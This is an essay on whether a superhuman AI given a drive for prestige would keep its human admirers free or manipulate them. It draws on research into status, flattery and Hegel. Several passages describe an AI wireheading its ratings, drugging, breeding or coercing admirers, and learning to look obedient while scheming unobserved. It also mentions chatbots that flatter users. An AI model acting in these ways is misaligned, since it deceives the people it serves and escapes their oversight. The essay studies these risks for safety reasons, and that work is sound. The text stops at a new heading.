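# Would a superhuman agent that seeks prestige keep its human admirers free, or corrupt them?

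## What is prestige, and why does it seem to need free admirers?

Prestige is social rank that other people grant freely to someone whose skill or knowledge they value. Anthropologists and psychologists contrast it with dominance, which is rank won by force or threat, where others defer because they would suffer for refusing. A hunter has prestige if the young men of his camp follow him around hoping to learn how he tracks game, and dominance if he takes their meat because nobody dares to stop him. *Social Status*, an essay by Kevin Simler on the site Melting Asphalt, describes the two as near opposites, since people avoid a dominant person, who takes privileges by force, but admirers seek out a prestigious person and give him privileges willingly.

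Suppose engineers built an agent far more capable than any human and gave it something like the human wish to be admired. Prestige comes only from people who could have withheld it, so such an agent might have a reason to keep people alive, free and able to judge. But it might find it easier to frighten its admirers, change them or make new ones. How much the wish for admiration could protect people depends first on what prestige is among humans, and on how far it rests on the freedom of those who give it.

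### Why anyone defers to a person who poses no threat

*Dominance in Humans* (Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, 2022) reviews the standard explanation from evolutionary game theory for deference to the strong. Two animals meet over a resource, and each can either fight for all of it or accept a peaceful share. Fights can cause injury, so an animal that can tell it would probably lose does better to yield at once, and a group of such animals forms a stable pecking order. This does not explain why people defer to a good hunter who threatens nobody.

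In *The evolution of prestige* (2001), the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed an "information goods" theory of prestige, so called because prestigious people have knowledge to offer. People live by skills that few could work out alone, and learning from someone else is easier than trial and error. Learners benefit most when they choose a good model (the field's word for the person one copies), so natural selection favoured those who could compare the candidates and imitate the most successful.

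However, a learner cannot pick up tracking or plant medicine at a glance. He has to get close to the model and stay there, so learners came to gain access by listening to the model, praising him, doing him favours and giving way to his wishes. Henrich and Gil-White use the word "sycophantically" for this behaviour. An admirer who wants to keep that access has a reason to say pleasant things whether or not they are true, so prestige involves some flattery from the start.

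Once many people behave this way, their deference becomes useful information for everyone else. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige-biased social learning*, a review of research on the theory, give the example of hunting large, widely scattered game. The size of the catch depends on much besides skill, so a newcomer would have to watch for a long time to find out who hunts best. But he can see at once whom the other hunters listen to and start by copying that man. In experiments on this kind of cue by Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012), the "prestigious" model differed from the other only in that bystanders preferred to look at him or her.

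A learner who finds a better teacher, or has learned all that his current one can show him, is free to defer to someone else. Dominant people can lose their followers too. Zeng and colleagues use "leverage" to mean the power subordinates have over a superior when they supply a benefit he cannot force them to provide, and they list how human foragers came to have a good deal of it. Marriage customs and gift partnerships gave people ties to other bands, so they could leave a bully. Language let the weak conspire, and spears and poisoned arrows let them kill a tyrant from ambush at little risk. A dominant man whose followers desert him loses their services, but a prestigious man loses his rank itself, because it consists of their deference, and he can regain it only by being worth following.

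### Do both routes lead to rank?

Some psychologists doubt that adults can win rank by intimidation, and others hold that intimidation is the basis of all human rank. In *Two Ways to the Top* (2013), Cheng, Tracy and colleagues ran what they describe as the first study to test dominance and prestige in the same groups. They placed 191 Canadian students in 36 same-sex groups of four to six strangers. Each student privately ranked 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. Each group then had 20 minutes to agree on a joint ranking, with a small cash bonus for a good one. Afterwards the students privately rated one another for dominance, on statements such as "I'm afraid of him/her", and for prestige, on statements such as "I respect and admire him/her".

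The researchers measured influence partly by asking group members and two outside observers who had seemed influential. They also wanted a measure that did not depend on anyone's opinion, so they compared each student's private ranking with the group's final one. For student *i* in group *j*, the score was

influence = −Σ |private rank of item *k* − group's rank of item *k*|, summed over the 15 items.

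A score near zero means that the group ended up close to where that student had begun. The correlations came out as follows.

| What the researchers measured | Correlation with dominance | Correlation with prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Influence as group members saw it | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Influence as outside observers saw it | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Closeness of the group's ranking to the student's own | 0.17 | 0.17 |
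| How much group members liked the student | −0.06 | 0.73 |

Both routes worked, and they were separate, with almost no correlation between students' dominance and prestige scores (0.01). Only prestige was associated with being liked. In a follow-up, 59 other students watched clips of the discussions while a camera tracked their eyes, and they looked longer at people they judged either dominant or prestigious.

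The correlation of 0.17 in the third row accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation, so students who frightened or impressed their groups looked far more influential than they were, judging by the final rankings. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people resist overturning decisions they have already made in private. The students had also met only that day, would soon part, and could do one another little harm, so "dominance" here is closer to pushiness than to terror.

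Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2020), in *Psychological foundations of human status allocation*, doubted that groups of strangers in a laboratory work like established ones, so they tried a different method. They split the two routes into the ability to benefit others, the willingness to do so, the ability to harm others, and the willingness to do so. They already had ratings from 2,751 people in 14 nations of how much each of 240 traits, acts and events (such as being physically strong or doing charity work) raises or lowers a person's status among their peers. They then asked 515 Americans what each item revealed about the four ingredients.

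When one statistical model included all four factors, the ability and the willingness to benefit others both predicted status well, with standardised coefficients between 0.28 and 0.60. The ability to harm others slightly predicted status for men (0.11) but did not reliably predict it for women, and the willingness to harm others did not reliably predict it for either sex. Durkee and colleagues concluded that being able to hurt people does not reliably raise anyone's status unless people also expect to benefit from it, as they might from a strong man who defends the group.

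Cheng, Tracy and Henrich (2020), who defend the two-route theory, soon objected in *Dominance is necessary to explain human status hierarchies* that the four ingredients overlapped so heavily in the data that the model could not separate their effects. Zeng and colleagues add that some translations of the survey biased the answers by rendering "status" with terms for reputation, or even with the local word for prestige. They report that dominance was important in a reanalysis, though less so than prestige. Durkee's team also reanalysed the data, and they report in *Status foundations* that benefits were still the more important predictor.

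The two sides in this exchange ended up agreeing more than their titles suggest. Both find that helping people does more for a person's rank than being able to hurt them. They still disagree about whether fear alone can raise a person's rank, which depends partly on what rank means. Zeng and colleagues point out that a dominant person gets his way against other people's preferences, so a survey about esteem will miss much of what he gains. That is a real gap in a study of obedience, but esteem is the right thing to measure in a study of admiration, and threats do little to raise it.

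Evidence from outside the laboratory fits this reading. *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance* (Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues, 2025, preprint) reports on 496 people in four rural Colombian communities. Residents said which neighbours they saw as prestigious or dominant, and whom they trusted, liked and feared. They also played games in which they could give resources to neighbours, take from them, or pay to make them poorer. Prestigious people had more friends, and their neighbours trusted them more, gave them more, and exploited and punished them less. Dominant people also had more friends and received more, perhaps because many held some local authority, but their neighbours feared and distrusted them and singled them out for exploitation and punishment. Redhead and colleagues call dominance a precarious strategy.

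Coercing one's neighbours is precarious because they can hit back. Zeng and colleagues also describe how an admired person can escape that constraint. Followers who gather round a respected leader form a coalition that he can use to punish the disloyal. In larger societies, prestige brings fame, wealth and office, each of which gives some control over other people's lives. A person can therefore earn admiration first and then gain the power to coerce, without his admirers intending it.

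### Does prestige go to the skilled?

Henrich and Gil-White's explanation would fail if learners regularly admired the wrong people, because deferring to them would have been a waste of effort. They therefore predict that skilled and knowledgeable people will tend to have prestige. Jiménez and Mesoudi found the tests of this prediction suggestive but not clear-cut. They cite in its favour a study of more than a thousand ethnographic texts on leadership, from 60 cultures, which linked prestige with knowledge and skill. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, researchers asked people to rank photographs of hunters and then tested the hunters. The men with higher reputations shot more accurately, could draw a heavier bow and knew more animal calls, although their eyesight was no better.

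Studies of the Tsimane in the Bolivian Amazon have produced conflicting results. One team found a strong link between hunting ability and respect. Another found no link between a man's importance in the village and his knowledge of medicinal plants, but the villagers had mostly named men who held formal posts, so the study did not separate prestige from office. Two studies in Fiji found the expected pattern, but they asked people whom they believed to be knowledgeable or successful and did not test what those people could do. Jiménez and Mesoudi conclude that it is hard to say with conviction whether prestige and skill go together, and they expect prestige to follow perceived success more closely than real success.

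That expectation matters to anyone who hopes that seeking prestige will lead to good conduct. Durkee and colleagues note that psychologists who trace rank to competence already accept that a person can gain status by making others overrate him, for example by appearing confident. Such a person's admirers defer to him freely but are still wrong about him. An admirer can therefore lack either the freedom to refuse deference or the competence to judge who deserves it. In studies of human prestige, there is much stronger evidence that admirers are free than that they judge competently.

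### Is the giving really free?

In *Prestige As Mob-Enforced Dominance*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson disputes how free admirers are. Simler had earlier offered what he called a more cynical alternative to Henrich and Gil-White, in which prestige is a kind of credit for the good a person does for others, and people defer to the prestigious because they benefit from being on their team. Hanson thinks this is not nearly cynical enough. In both accounts, admirers follow their own interests or opinions, and Hanson denies that they have that much freedom.

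Hanson's examples come from people whose work involves giving out prestige. An academic who reviews papers and praises the ones she privately likes best may get no more invitations to review. Someone who organises a conference and leaves out the expected speakers will lose reputation. Elite firms hire graduates with prestigious records because their clients demand a prestigious aura. Hanson adds that organisations tell him they have no objection to his views but cannot risk inviting him, because of what a hostile crowd might do to them. In each case, the evaluator gives the respect that an audience requires. Hanson concludes that dominance is direct power and prestige is indirect power that a "local mob" enforces.

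One way to test whether prestige depends on fear of the crowd is to look at how people behave in private. In the Colombian games, players knew who would receive their gifts, but the recipients and neighbours did not learn who had given what. Players still favoured prestigious people. Cheng's students also gave their ratings privately, and they were rating strangers who had arrived with no reputation for a crowd to defend. Neither case is decisive, since people who have learned to honour somebody in public may continue out of habit in private. But if prestige depended only on fear of the crowd, we would expect deference to fall sharply in private, and in Colombia it did not.

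The theory Hanson is attacking can also explain why evaluators copy one another. Newcomers who cannot judge skill for themselves look to see whom others respect, so a crowd of them will agree even if no one punishes dissent. From outside, this borrowing of information looks much the same as enforced conformity, and Hanson gives no method for telling them apart. When a commenter protested that prestige is only *sometimes* a matter of enforcement, he replied that he had never claimed it had a single function. This leaves a narrower claim, that deference is partly enforced where evaluators must themselves answer to an audience, which is hard to dispute.

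In Hanson's examples, the threat comes from the crowd, which the admired person does not usually command. A famous professor cannot order strangers to shun a critical reviewer. She depends on judgments she does not control, and the hopeful argument about AI requires little more than that for admiration to count as "freely given". But an agent that could steer the crowd could let its admirers police one another without ever threatening any of them itself.

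### From human prestige to an artificial agent

The agent in question is hypothetical. People usually imagine it as a brain-like AGI, an artificial general intelligence that learns and is motivated by algorithms like those of the human brain. Its designers would write a reward function for it rather than a list of goals. A reward function is the part of a learning agent that scores what happens, or what the agent thinks, as good or bad, and so shapes what the agent comes to want. Humans have something comparable. Nobody has to teach a child that a burn hurts or that sugar is pleasant, and many of the child's later plans grow out of these reactions.

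The designers then have to decide what the function should reward. If it rewards only success at tasks, the agent has no particular reason to care what happens to people. Humans are the obvious example of intelligent creatures that care about one another's good opinion, and they often behave decently because of it when no one is supervising them. A designer might therefore try to copy that part of human nature by giving the agent a prestige drive, a built-in motive to be liked and admired. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed that the human motive comes from a brain reward he calls Approval Reward, which makes it pleasant when people we value feel good about us.

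The hope that such a drive would protect people can be set out in four steps:

1. The agent wants prestige among humans.
2. Prestige must be freely given, by judges competent to recognise what they admire.
3. So the agent needs judges who are free and competent.
4. So it keeps humans alive, free and competent.

Research on human status gives some support to the argument's claim that admirers must be free. People who rely on threats win compliance but little esteem, and they attract retaliation. There is less support for the claim that admirers must be competent judges, because people plainly enjoy prestige that rests on a mistake. There is also a gap between the argument's first two steps. Scientists define prestige as freely given, but what the agent wants will depend on what its reward function responds to, which may not match that definition.

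The opposing worry is that the drive would respond to signs of admiration, which a sufficiently capable agent could obtain by threatening people, altering their minds, breeding more devoted humans or building artificial admirers. The agent could then save the resources needed to keep humans free and competent.

Both the hope and the worry rest on two assumptions. The first is that nobody can stop the agent, which far exceeds people in planning, persuasion and technology. Human admirers have never had to rely entirely on the good intentions of the people they admire, because they could leave, band together against them or, as a last resort, kill them. None of these would work against this agent, so any restraint has to come from its own motives. The second assumption is that the agent cares at least somewhat about human admiration, since otherwise it would have no use for admirers of any kind.

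## Does wanting to be admired mean wanting the admiration to be free?

Even if prestige is by definition freely given, someone who pursues it may want something else. A runner may want a gold medal, or she may want to have won the race. Both desires lead her to train, and they lead her to act differently only if someone offers to sell her the medal. She can't buy a victory, because winning a fixed race doesn't count as one, but that gives a runner who only wants the medal no reason to refuse the offer.

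Human appetites have the same gap. Sweet foods gave our ancestors energy, but our taste for sweetness responds to what touches the tongue, so saccharin satisfies it while supplying almost no energy. A prestige drive might likewise respond to something that usually accompanies freely given admiration. Deserving admiration has often been a good way for a person of ordinary powers to get this, but an agent that nobody can stop would have other ways to get it.

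### Five things a prestige drive could aim at

Suppose the agent finds a cure for a disease, and the people it cures admire it. Its reward function might score several things in this scene as good.

The agent might respond to signs of admiration, such as smiles, letters of thanks or a high rating. Its admirers would then matter to it only as a source of those signs. It could get more letters from a program that writes them, or alter the rating directly. Altering the rating would be wireheading, which means getting reward by tampering with whatever measures success.

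The reward function might instead depend on what the patients feel at that moment. A forced smile would then produce no reward, and neither would a letter from a program that feels nothing. But a drug that made the patients feel adoration would produce as much reward as the cure.

An agent rewarded for total future admiration would plan much further ahead. Admirers who do not exist yet would count toward the total, so the agent would gain by producing more of them, making each one more devoted, and removing anything that might later lower their opinion of it.

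If the agent wanted freely given admiration, these shortcuts would fail, because each patient would have to be able to decide that the cure was overrated. The agent might also want to *deserve* admiration, which would require making a cure that works and treating the patients well, whether or not anyone noticed.

Some simple notation makes the differences plainer. Let *a*ᵢ(*t*) stand for how strongly person *i* admires the agent at time *t*. An agent that cares about feelings now tries to raise the sum of *a*ᵢ(now) over the people it is dealing with. An agent that cares about the total tries to raise

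total = Σ *a*ᵢ(*t*), summed over all people *i* and all future times *t*,

and it can lengthen the list of people. An agent that cares about free admiration multiplies each term by a factor *f*ᵢ(*t*), which is 1 if that person could have withheld the admiration and 0 if not. Take a town of 1,000 free people, 600 of whom admire the agent equally, and count each admirer as 1. The sum is 600 with or without the extra factor. If the agent altered all 1,000 so that they could not help admiring it, the plain sum would rise to 1,000 and the sum of free admiration would fall to zero.

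| Aim | What would satisfy it | What it implies for humans |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of admiration | Applause, ratings or messages of praise from any source | The agent can do without people once it can produce the signs itself |
| Admirers' feelings now | Real admiration in the people present, however it came about | People have to be alive and conscious, but the agent may deceive or drug them |
| The total of future admiration | As much admiration as possible over all time | The agent gains by breeding or altering admirers, and today's humans may be in its way |
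| Admiration that is freely given | Admiration from people who could have withheld it | The agent has to leave its admirers able to judge and to refuse |
| Deserving admiration | Being good by some standard, noticed or not | People are as safe as the standard makes them, and admirers are optional |

The third step of the hopeful argument follows directly only if the agent wants admiration to be freely given. Even then, the agent might keep a few thousand free people and get rid of everyone else, or it might create far more free people than anyone now would choose. Freedom also comes in degrees, which a factor of 1 or 0 can't represent. And a reward function can use such a factor only if something in the agent detects whether people could have refused, and that detector can be wrong, just as a detector of admiration can.

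### Adam Smith on praise and praiseworthiness

Adam Smith separated the wish for admiration from the wish to deserve it in the final edition of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1790). People want "not only praise, but praiseworthiness", he wrote, meaning that they want to be fit objects of praise even if nobody praises them. He thought much of the pleasure of praise comes from this second desire, because praise reassures us that we have earned it. Praise we know to be mistaken should therefore please us very little. Smith's example is a woman who paints her face. He says compliments on her complexion ought to embarrass her, since they remind her what people would think of her real one.

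Smith knew that some people enjoy groundless applause. His example was a man who entertains others with stories of adventures he never had. Smith called this vanity and blamed it on weakness and folly. His account therefore partly describes people and partly sets a standard for them, and only experiments can show how many of us meet that standard.

Smith also argued that people need both desires, because someone who wanted only approval would want just to *appear* fit for society, and would be content to fake virtue and conceal vice. A designer who gave a machine the human love of praise without the love of praiseworthiness would build one that is content to do the same.

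An agent that wants to deserve admiration may have little need for human judges. Smith thought we need other people's opinion in proportion to how much we doubt our own. He observed that mathematicians are often indifferent to how the public receives their work because they can be certain it is true, while poets suffer terribly from bad reviews because they can never be sure their work is good. A superhuman agent could probably tell better than any patient whether its cure was good, so it would have little use for the patients' verdict as evidence. An agent could also deserve admiration for its mathematics without any humans around, so its wish to deserve admiration would protect people only if its standard of merit included treating them well.

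### How Approval Reward works

Steven Byrnes treats Approval Reward as one of dozens of parts of the brain's reward function. He attributes it to a few small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a brain region that also helps control hunger. Nobody has found these cells yet, so the biology is conjecture.

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes describes the central case as an encounter between two people who are paying attention to each other. It feels good to me when the other person, Zoe, seems to feel good, and bad when she seems to feel bad. I therefore come to want Zoe to like me and what I am doing.

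How strongly I react depends on who Zoe is. In Byrnes's theory, the brain keeps a running estimate of whether each person is a friend or an enemy. A friend's displeasure hurts, but an enemy's may be enjoyable. My reaction also grows with Zoe's importance, which my brain registers as bodily arousal. Byrnes calls the people whose opinions count most "friends and idols". He remarks that thirteen-year-olds copy the manners of seventeen-year-olds and ignore those of forty-year-olds.

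Byrnes thinks people can get this reward even when they are alone, because the human reward function also responds to the contents of thoughts. Most artificial learning systems get reward only for things that an observer could see, such as an action or its result. The thought of Zoe being pleased resembles the sight of it, so imagining her reaction sets off a weaker version of the same reward. Imagining an onlooker takes no effort and can be done at any time, and Byrnes suspects that many people do it thousands of times a day without noticing. He thinks this is where pride comes from. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans can enjoy putting on a pair when he is alone, because in the back of his mind his friends are looking at him.

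Prestige-seeking follows from the same reward. Zoe may feel good because of something I have just done for her, but she may also be glad to see me because she likes and admires me in general. If that feels good to me, I will try to become someone people are glad to see. In an older post, *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes supposed that people have one innate drive to feel liked or admired and another to feel feared. He still thinks the wish to be feared is separate, but he now regards the wish to be admired as one of several effects of Approval Reward. The theory is young and still changing. In June 2026 he added a notice to the top of another post, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, advising people not to read the post.

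Byrnes suggests that I might be pleased to bring Zoe good news because she will think more of me in future, or just because she is about to be happy. He prefers the second explanation but considers the distinction minor and says that the two predict much the same behaviour. That is probably true of humans, but the two motives could lead a superhuman agent to act very differently, since a desire for future esteem, unlike a concern with people's feelings now, can grow into a plan for increasing the total of future admiration.

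This mechanism responds to Zoe's apparent feelings, to who she is and to how much she matters, but not to whether she was free to feel otherwise. A smile that I know to be forced will not satisfy me, because I do not believe the person likes me, but sincere adoration produced by a drug or by careful breeding could. Byrnes also notes that disapproval can fail to register if one stops paying attention to the critic, decides that the critic is an enemy or a nobody, or wrongly believes that the critic is pleased. Because disapproval hurts, people have a motive to bring these conditions about. It is ordinary for a man whose friends dislike his interests to drift away and find new friends who admire them.

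Pride can still make me want admiration to be free. If my friends and idols despise people who enjoy hollow praise, I will feel ashamed when I imagine them watching me enjoy it. But my dislike of hollow praise then depends on what my friends despise, and in other company I might never acquire it.

### The robot that only wants to be seen

A simpler plan would be to reward a machine whenever it behaves well. Byrnes imagines an engineer who secretly presses a reward button each time she notices her robot following the rules. Byrnes thinks the robot would learn something closer to a "desire to be noticed following the rules" than to the pride a well-brought-up child takes in following them, and that it would be deceitful and ruthless underneath.

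His reason is that the button press depends on what the engineer sees. She presses when she sees the robot keep a rule and doesn't press when she sees it break one. If it breaks a rule behind her back and then appears to have behaved, she presses again. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes makes the general point that a penalty for lying and stealing looks the same to the learner as a penalty for getting caught. Over many trials, the button will always reward looking obedient and will sometimes reward unobserved rule-breaking, so a capable learner will end up aiming to look obedient. The mathematics of learning thus leads to the same prediction Smith made about a creature that wants only approval.

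Approval Reward is supposed to escape the problem because it can respond to a thought. If I consider cheating a friend who will never find out, I picture his face and it hurts before I have done anything. Byrnes describes this as an influence, possibly a very small one, and doesn't claim that it makes people reliably honest in private. But it persists even when people know they won't be caught, much as someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside may stay anxious while knowing that the spider can't get out.

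No one knows how to build this into a machine. Byrnes says that the details of Approval Reward in humans are still uncertain, and that an artificial agent would not grow up with a human body, at human speed, in a human society. He also expects developers to leave it out by default. But the spider example matters more to the question of freedom than these engineering problems do. If anxiety can persist in someone who knows he is safe, then pleasure at praise might persist in someone who knows the praise is empty.

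### Praise that people know to be empty

To test this question, Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had 41 people work with a computer on a cooperative task. The computer gave some people praise they had reason to think was sincere, others flattery they knew had nothing to do with how well they were doing, and the rest neutral comments. The flattered people still felt better than those who got neutral comments, thought they had performed better, enjoyed the interaction more and had a higher opinion of the computer. They responded much as people did to the sincere praise.

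This result is striking because the praise lacked almost everything that is supposed to make admiration valuable. It did not depend on merit, and nobody was there to admire anything. But with only about 14 people in each group, the experiment could show a difference between sincere praise and flattery only if sincere praise worked much better. The similarity between them is therefore weak evidence that people do not care which they get. The difference between flattery and neutral comments is better supported.

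Later studies are mixed. *Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson*, a study of simulated onlookers in virtual reality, mentions an experiment by Johnson, Gardner and a colleague in which only people with a lot of computer experience responded to a computer's flattery as they would to a person's. *Media Inequality in Conversation*, by Shechtman and Horowitz, challenges the broader claim that people treat computers like other people. It reports that people behave differently in a typed conversation with a computer than in one with a person. A computer's compliment can therefore be pleasant without being worth as much as a human one.

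Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, studied how people react to compliments they see through. In one study, according to HKUST's *The Business of Emotion*, they gave 55 students a blatantly flattering leaflet from an invented department store. They recorded the students' immediate and considered reactions to the store, and questioned them again three days later. Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far* adds that the leaflet praised its readers' sense of style, and that they overwhelmingly recognised it as a way to sell clothes.

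Participants' considered opinion of the store took the motive for the flattery into account. Their instant reaction was warmer, and it better predicted whether they said they would shop there or join the store's club. In another test, people who had first written about something they wanted to change in themselves were more susceptible to flattery, and people who had written about a trait they valued were less so. In their abstract, reprinted in the American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*, Chan and Sengupta conclude that the favourable first reaction persists alongside the sceptical judgment.

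Whoever wrote the leaflet had never met the students, so its compliments could not have expressed admiration for them. But the researchers were measuring attitudes to a shop. A reader may feel slightly warmer towards a shop that has complimented her without thinking she has gained prestige or wanting more leaflets. The motive at issue is stronger than enjoying a compliment, because it would lead an agent to seek compliments.

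### When people discount praise

Flattery between people generally works, but only to a limited extent. In *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (1996), Gordon pooled earlier research on ingratiation, meaning behaviour intended to make somebody like you. Ingratiation had only a small positive effect on how people rated the ingratiator's performance, and a significantly larger one on how much they liked him. Both the tactic and its transparency affected the size of the effect. Higgins and colleagues, who combined studies of influence at work in 2003, found that ingratiation correlated at 0.33 with ratings in the laboratory and at 0.21 in real workplaces, where it accounted for roughly 4 per cent of the variation. Managers seem to like people who flatter them but still keep some independent judgment of their work.

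People are much less likely to see through flattery when it is aimed at them. In *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery* (2002), a set of experiments, the Dutch psychologist Roos Vonk traced flattery's success to people's wish to think well of themselves. In the encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, Vonk explains that onlookers quickly notice when a subordinate is flattering a superior, because they can see what the subordinate stands to gain. The superior is less suspicious. Both get something they want, so neither has much reason to examine what is going on, and the flatterer may not realize he is being insincere.

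*Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) reports seven main and six supplementary studies, with 4,612 participants in all, on how people judge leaders who do favours for flatterers. Observers thought such leaders naive and consistently rated them as less competent, although a leader they did not know could seem warmer for granting the favour. Someone who wants a reputation for good judgment therefore has a practical reason to refuse empty praise in public. That reason would disappear if nobody was watching, or if everyone watching was also a flatterer.

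The best evidence that sincerity itself is rewarding comes from a brain-imaging study, *Sincere praise and flattery* (Fujiwara, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2023), in which 34 students at a Japanese university searched for a letter T among Ls. After each attempt, one of three cartoon faces gave a comment. The sincere face called fast answers excellent and slow ones excellent but slow. The flattering face gave the same glowing comment whatever the speed, and the third face produced only a row of Xs. Students had practised beforehand and knew which face was which.

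The right nucleus accumbens, a small region that responds to rewards such as food and money, was more active during sincere praise than during flattery, even though the sincere face also gave criticism. Another reward region was more active in students who saw a bigger difference in reliability between the two faces. The study fits Smith's view that we value praise for what we learn from it about ourselves. But the sincere face was less predictable, which could also explain the result, since reward regions respond strongly to good news that a person was not sure of getting.

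Fujiwara and colleagues also mention marketing research in which flattery made customers trust a salesperson less and feel less willing to buy. *When and How Ingratiation Boosts Coworker-Directed Cooperative Behavior* (2026) cites research in which superiors undermined subordinates who tried to win their favor. So people value praise less, sometimes much less, once its purpose is plain, though how much of the initial pleasure remains varies.

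The desire for admiration also varies between people. Psychologists in Japan measure "praise-seeking" with a questionnaire, and Fujiwara's team describe some people as preferring praise whether or not they deserve it. Among students who scored high, one brain region was less active when the sincere face commented on a slow answer than when the flattering face did. The researchers tentatively suggest that these students were shutting out criticism to protect their self-esteem. An engineer therefore has no single human prestige drive to copy, and a drive modelled on Smith's mathematicians would lead to very different behaviour from one modelled on keen praise-seekers.

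### Bought followers and artificial audiences

Outside the laboratory, many people have paid for admirers they knew to be fake. *The Follower Factory* (Confessore, Dance and colleagues, 2018), a New York Times investigation, found that a company called Devumi had sold more than 200 million Twitter followers. Its over 200,000 customers included actors, athletes and politicians. It had at least 3.5 million automated accounts, which it sold many times over.

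Most of these customers were probably buying false admirers to win real ones. Several told the reporters that their careers had come to depend on looking influential. A high follower count persuades real people that somebody is worth attention because, as research on prestige has found, newcomers look to see whom others respect. The real admirers would be free to walk away, but the buyer would still have deceived them. Someone can therefore want the admiration of free people and still mislead them on a large scale, unless being free includes being properly informed.

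That explanation doesn't apply to an app with no other human users. In 2020 an app called Botnet offered its users a million adoring bots. In September 2024 the developer Michael Sayman released SocialAI, which looks like Twitter except that the user is the only human on it. Users choose the kinds of followers they want, such as fans, sceptics or trolls, and a language model writes the replies. No outsider sees the follower count, so users can't impress other people with it.

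People who enjoy such an app get something from an audience they know does not exist, but it need not be admiration. Sayman presented SocialAI as a place to reflect and get feedback, and a user who picks sceptics and trolls is evidently not there to be adored. The number of people who tried it out of curiosity is weak evidence of how satisfying it is. Praise from software has since spread far beyond such novelties, because ordinary chatbots tend to flatter their users. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines this tendency. Byrnes has raised the possibility that we will all become addicted to sycophantic digital friends, as a case in which what Approval Reward makes people want could differ from social status as we usually understand it.

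### Do people care about freedom, or only about believing in it?

These experiments varied whether the praise depended on performance, or whether the flatterer had something to gain, but not whether the admirer was free. An ambitious employee who flatters his boss is free to stop, yet his praise is still poor evidence of the boss's merit. The experiments bear on freedom only indirectly, because praise that somebody could not have withheld also gives its recipient no information. A person who values sincere praise for its information should therefore dislike unfree praise too.

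The results make most sense if people respond to praise quickly, with little regard for where it came from, and then judge it more slowly with its source in mind. The quick response explains why a computer's empty compliments could cheer people up. The slower judgment explains why shoppers rated the leaflet lower and why observers look down on a leader who falls for flattery. But this judgment depends on suspicion, and Vonk's work suggests that people are least suspicious when the praise is for themselves. So people mostly care about *believing* that admiration is sincere and free, and they seldom try hard to find out whether it is.

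Some people do try to find out whether they are admired on merit. In the early 1980s the novelist Doris Lessing, who was already famous, submitted two novels under the name Jane Somers, partly because she wanted reviewers to judge them without knowing who wrote them. Her own British publisher turned the first one down. If Lessing had wanted only a comfortable belief that she deserved her admiration, she would not have risked this humiliation to test it. Her case shows that a person can care about the facts, though her experiment is remembered partly because so few successful people try one.

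In one respect, the hopeful argument is stronger for an artificial agent than for a flattered manager. The manager can sincerely believe in his admirers because the flatterers did the deceiving. An agent that altered its own admirers would know what it had done, so a drive that required it to believe in their freedom might hold it back. But it might avoid knowing by leaving the management of its admirers to another system and never asking about the methods, as people already avoid looking into praise that pleases them. And if its designers had copied only the quick response to praise, it would not need to avoid the knowledge, just as the people in Fogg and Nass's experiment felt better after praise they knew was empty.

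## Is compelled admiration worthless to the one who compels it?

Compelled admiration is praise or deference given under threat. A superhuman agent could easily obtain it, and from a distance it looks much like sincere admiration. Several philosophers have argued that people who compel admiration cheat themselves, because the threat destroys whatever made it worth having. If they are right, even an agent that nobody could stop would have a reason of its own not to threaten its admirers.

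### Hegel's master and Kojève's

The most famous version comes from a short, abstract passage on lordship and bondage in Hegel's *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807). Hegel starts by claiming that a being exists as self-conscious "only by being acknowledged" by another. When two such beings meet, each is certain of its own independence but has nothing outside itself to confirm it. They fight to the death, each trying to prove that it cares about more than staying alive.

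If one fighter dies, the survivor has shown his courage, but nobody is left to recognise him. If one fighter gives in to save his life, he becomes the bondsman, and the master enjoys the results of his work. The master also gets recognition of a sort, which Hegel calls "one-sided and unequal". He wanted confirmation from an independent mind but has only "a dependent consciousness", since whatever the bondsman does is really the master's own act. Hegel argues more generally that recognition takes two people, so "action from one side only would be useless".

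Scholars disagree about whether Hegel meant any of this as a lesson about tyrants. According to a post on the Cambridge Blog, recent interpreters have argued that the chapter is not about social practices, and some read it as being about the relation between reason and the lower faculties within a single mind. The political reading owes much to Alexandre Kojève. Chris Arthur (1983) explains that Kojève's lectures in the 1930s made master and servant the centre of the whole book.

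In the English edition of those lectures, *An Introduction to the Reading of Hegel* (1969), Kojève holds that human desire differs from an animal's because it is directed at other people's desires. I want the other person to recognise "my value as his value". Patrick Riley's *Introduction to the Reading of Alexandre Kojeve* quotes him describing the first fight as one for "pure prestige", in which the future master values being called "Master" above his own life. In anthropologists' terms, the winner gains only dominance. Kojève thinks the winner ends up disappointed too, because the slave recognises him but he does not recognise the slave as a person whose opinion counts.

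For Hegel, the bondsman's recognition fails because he has no independence, and for Kojève it fails because the master looks down on him. A human master usually looks down on those who lack independence, but a superhuman agent might look down on free people as well. If contempt is enough to spoil recognition, free admirers would be as useless to the agent as slaves, and Kojève's argument would undermine the hope that a prestige drive protects people. The assumption that the agent values human admiration excludes that case at the start, but perhaps not later. In Byrnes's account of Approval Reward, the more important a person seems, the more their opinion matters, so an agent that had terrorised people into submission might no longer care much what they thought.

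### A lover and a king

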